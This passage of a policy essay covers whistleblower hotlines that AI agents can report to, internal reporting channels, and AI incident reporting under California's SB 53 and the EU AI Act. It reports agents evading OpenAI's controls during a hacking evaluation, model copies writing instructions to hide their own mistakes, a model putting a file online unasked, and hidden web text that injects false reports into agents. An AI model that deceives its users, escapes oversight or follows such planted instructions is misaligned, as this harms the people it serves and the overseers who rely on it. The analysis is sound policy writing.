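An agent contacts the hotline by sending a web request, the kind of message a browser uses to load a page. Multiplayer.it's *Ora gli agenti IA possono segnalarsi tra loro e denunciare comportamenti pericolosi* describes two ways to do this. The agent can send its report as data, as a person does by submitting an online form. If it can only load pages, it can write the report into the web address it asks for, and the hotline's computer receives the text as part of the request. Agents with very limited network access can therefore use the service.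 The other hotline, Agenthotline, is for agents with fewer restrictions and takes reports from the command line.

Replying to an AI agent that sent a report is harder than replying to a person. Maria could read an answer a week later, but an agent may have finished its task by then, and another copy of the same model would not normally remember the report.

Greenblatt also publishes encryption keys that an agent can use to send a message only he can read. The same keys appear on his profile, the hotline's page and his GitHub account, and he warns that nobody should trust them if they don't match. Comparing the keys helps an agent detect a fake hotline, but an agent that can reach only one of those pages can't compare them. An agent that can't run encryption software would have to send its report unencrypted. This is particularly risky if the report is in a web address, because servers that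 handle web traffic often log the addresses people request.

Multiplayer.it warns that agents can be mistaken and that people may manipulate their reports, so someone should always verify the reports. Mistaken reports could easily outnumber genuine ones. Suppose agents carry out a million tasks a day. In ten of them, an agent does something seriously wrong, and another agent reports half of these cases. In one of every 10,000 other tasks, an agent mistakes something harmless for wrongdoing and reports it. The hotline would receive five genuine reports and about 100 mistaken ones. Greenblatt might manage to check 105 reports a day for a while, but not if the number of tasks grew a hundredfold.

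Planted reports could be worse, because someone would have designed them to be convincing. A company could hide text on a web page telling visiting agents to report a competitor's model. The agents might then send honest-looking accounts of something that never happened. A person could also write to the hotline pretending to be an AI, though Greenblatt has asked people not to, since a web request doesn't prove whether a person or an AI sent it.

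Reporting can also conflict with ordinary security rules. An agent working on a company's unpublished code may not be able to explain a problem without revealing some of the code, and encryption only ensures that Greenblatt is the one who reads it. From the company's point of view, the agent has sent confidential material to a stranger. OpenAI's list of misaligned behaviour includes a model that put a file online without asking. A company that wants its agents to use an outside hotline should probably tell them explicitly and say what they may include. Otherwise it would have trouble distinguishing a well-meant report from a leak.

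An internal channel avoids some of these problems. *AIs as Whistleblowers* argues that AI companies should give such channels to the AI systems they use internally, and train the systems to use them. The paper mainly concerns misconduct such as stealing intellectual property or violating a safety framework. As AI systems take over more of a company's research, its employees may no longer see enough detail to notice and report such misconduct themselves.

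The drawback is that the company might ignore its own channel. OpenAI's staff investigated the alert of 27 June and let the evaluation continue. Outside researchers can't stop an evaluation, but they can ask the company about it and, if necessary, publish. It would be reasonable to have both channels and reserve the outside one for serious cases in which the internal one has failed. However, an agent may stop running before it is clear whether the internal channel has failed.

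It is also unclear whether the models most in need of monitoring would report anything. Copies of GPT-5.6 Sol wrote instructions to conceal their own mistakes, and a model that does this is unlikely to report them. A different model, without the same training, might report them more reliably. Neither hotline appears to have published an account of its reports, so there is no evidence yet on how many were genuine or whether any led to a fix.

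### California's route for the public

The public can also report some AI failures to a government. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect in January 2026, requires the state's Office of Emergency Services to provide a way for developers and members of the public to report a "critical safety incident". The law applies to frontier models, which it defines as general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations.

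The Act counts four things as critical safety incidents:

- someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- a developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury;
- a model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk. This doesn't count if it happens in an evaluation designed to elicit such behaviour.

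A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of several listed things, such as give expert help with a chemical weapon, carry out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evade the control of its developer or user.

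A developer must report a critical safety incident to the office within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The largest developers can face a civil penalty of up to $1 million for failing to report. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes how the company detects, investigates and externally reports such incidents.

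Most of the cases in earlier sections would not qualify:

| Case | Would it count under SB 53? |
|---|---|
| The attack on Hugging Face | Possibly, if the agents deceived OpenAI in order to subvert its controls |
| The Medicare files | Probably not, without injury, enormous damage or deception of OpenAI |
| GPT-5.6 Sol's instructions to hide mistakes | Probably not, because they concerned deceiving the user |
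| Allan Brooks and Maria's brother | Probably not, because neither case involves an obvious loss of control or bodily injury |
| A jailbreak that produces instructions for a chemical weapon | Not unless it leads to catastrophic harm |
| Flattery in GPT-4o and the decline in Claude | No |
| Twitter's biased photo cropping | No, because the model was far too small |

The Hugging Face case is the hardest. Nobody appears to have been hurt, so most of the definition doesn't apply. The agents did get round OpenAI's controls, and a cyberattack without human oversight is one of the dangers the Act lists. But finding a gap in those controls is not obviously a "deceptive technique" against OpenAI. OpenAI could also argue that it was running an evaluation, but that argument seems weaker because the evaluation was designed to test hacking, not whether agents would escape OpenAI's supervision.

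The deaths linked to chatbots are also hard to fit under the Act's threshold for catastrophe, which refers to a single incident. Even if there were more than 50 deaths and serious injuries, they would have happened in separate conversations over many months. A family could argue that a chatbot that encourages suicide is out of its developer's control. This argument has some chance because the Act does not define "loss of control", but it requires a very broad reading of the phrase.

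An incident report must include the date, a short description, the reasons the incident qualifies, and whether it involved a developer's internal use of a model. A developer can provide these details much more easily than a victim can. OpenAI could give all of them for the July attack. On 16 July, Hugging Face could have given the date and an excellent description, but it didn't know which model was involved, let alone whether the developer was using it internally.

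The office must review reports from developers, but reviewing reports from the public is optional, and the law doesn't entitle members of the public to a reply. By contrast, the largest developers must give certain employees an anonymous internal channel for raising concerns and monthly updates on what the company is doing about them.

California exempts incident reports from its public records law. This exemption protects trade secrets and details that attackers might use. The office may pass the reports to the governor, the legislature, the federal government and other state agencies. From January 2027 it must also publish an annual summary of anonymised, combined information. The summary should show roughly how much the channel is used, but outsiders will not be able to look up a particular incident and see what became of it.

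The most awkward gap for victims is that SB 53 requires a developer to report to California but not to the organisation its agent has harmed. If the Medicare incident had qualified, OpenAI could have complied with the 15-day rule by telling a California office, without telling Australia. Other laws, such as those on data breaches, may require a company to tell the people affected.

### Incidents and complaints under the EU AI Act

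The European Union's AI Act separates incident reports from complaints. Providers of high-risk systems, such as some used in hiring or medicine, must report serious incidents to national authorities, generally within 15 days and sooner for deaths or major disruption to critical infrastructure. The Act defines a serious incident more broadly than California does, including serious harm to one person's health, to property or to the environment, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. But amendments that took effect in July 2026 postponed the main duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for some and 2 August 2028 for others, so these reports will probably have little practical effect before then. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models have had a separate duty to report serious incidents since 2 August 2025, which the European Commission has been able to enforce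 since 2 August 2026. An internal research model that nobody offers in Europe may fall outside that duty. Since August 2026, anyone with grounds to believe that someone has broken the Act has been able to complain to a national authority. If Maria lived in Europe, she would not have to prove a catastrophe to complain, but she would have to connect what happened to her brother with a rule in the Act, which is harder than describing what happened.
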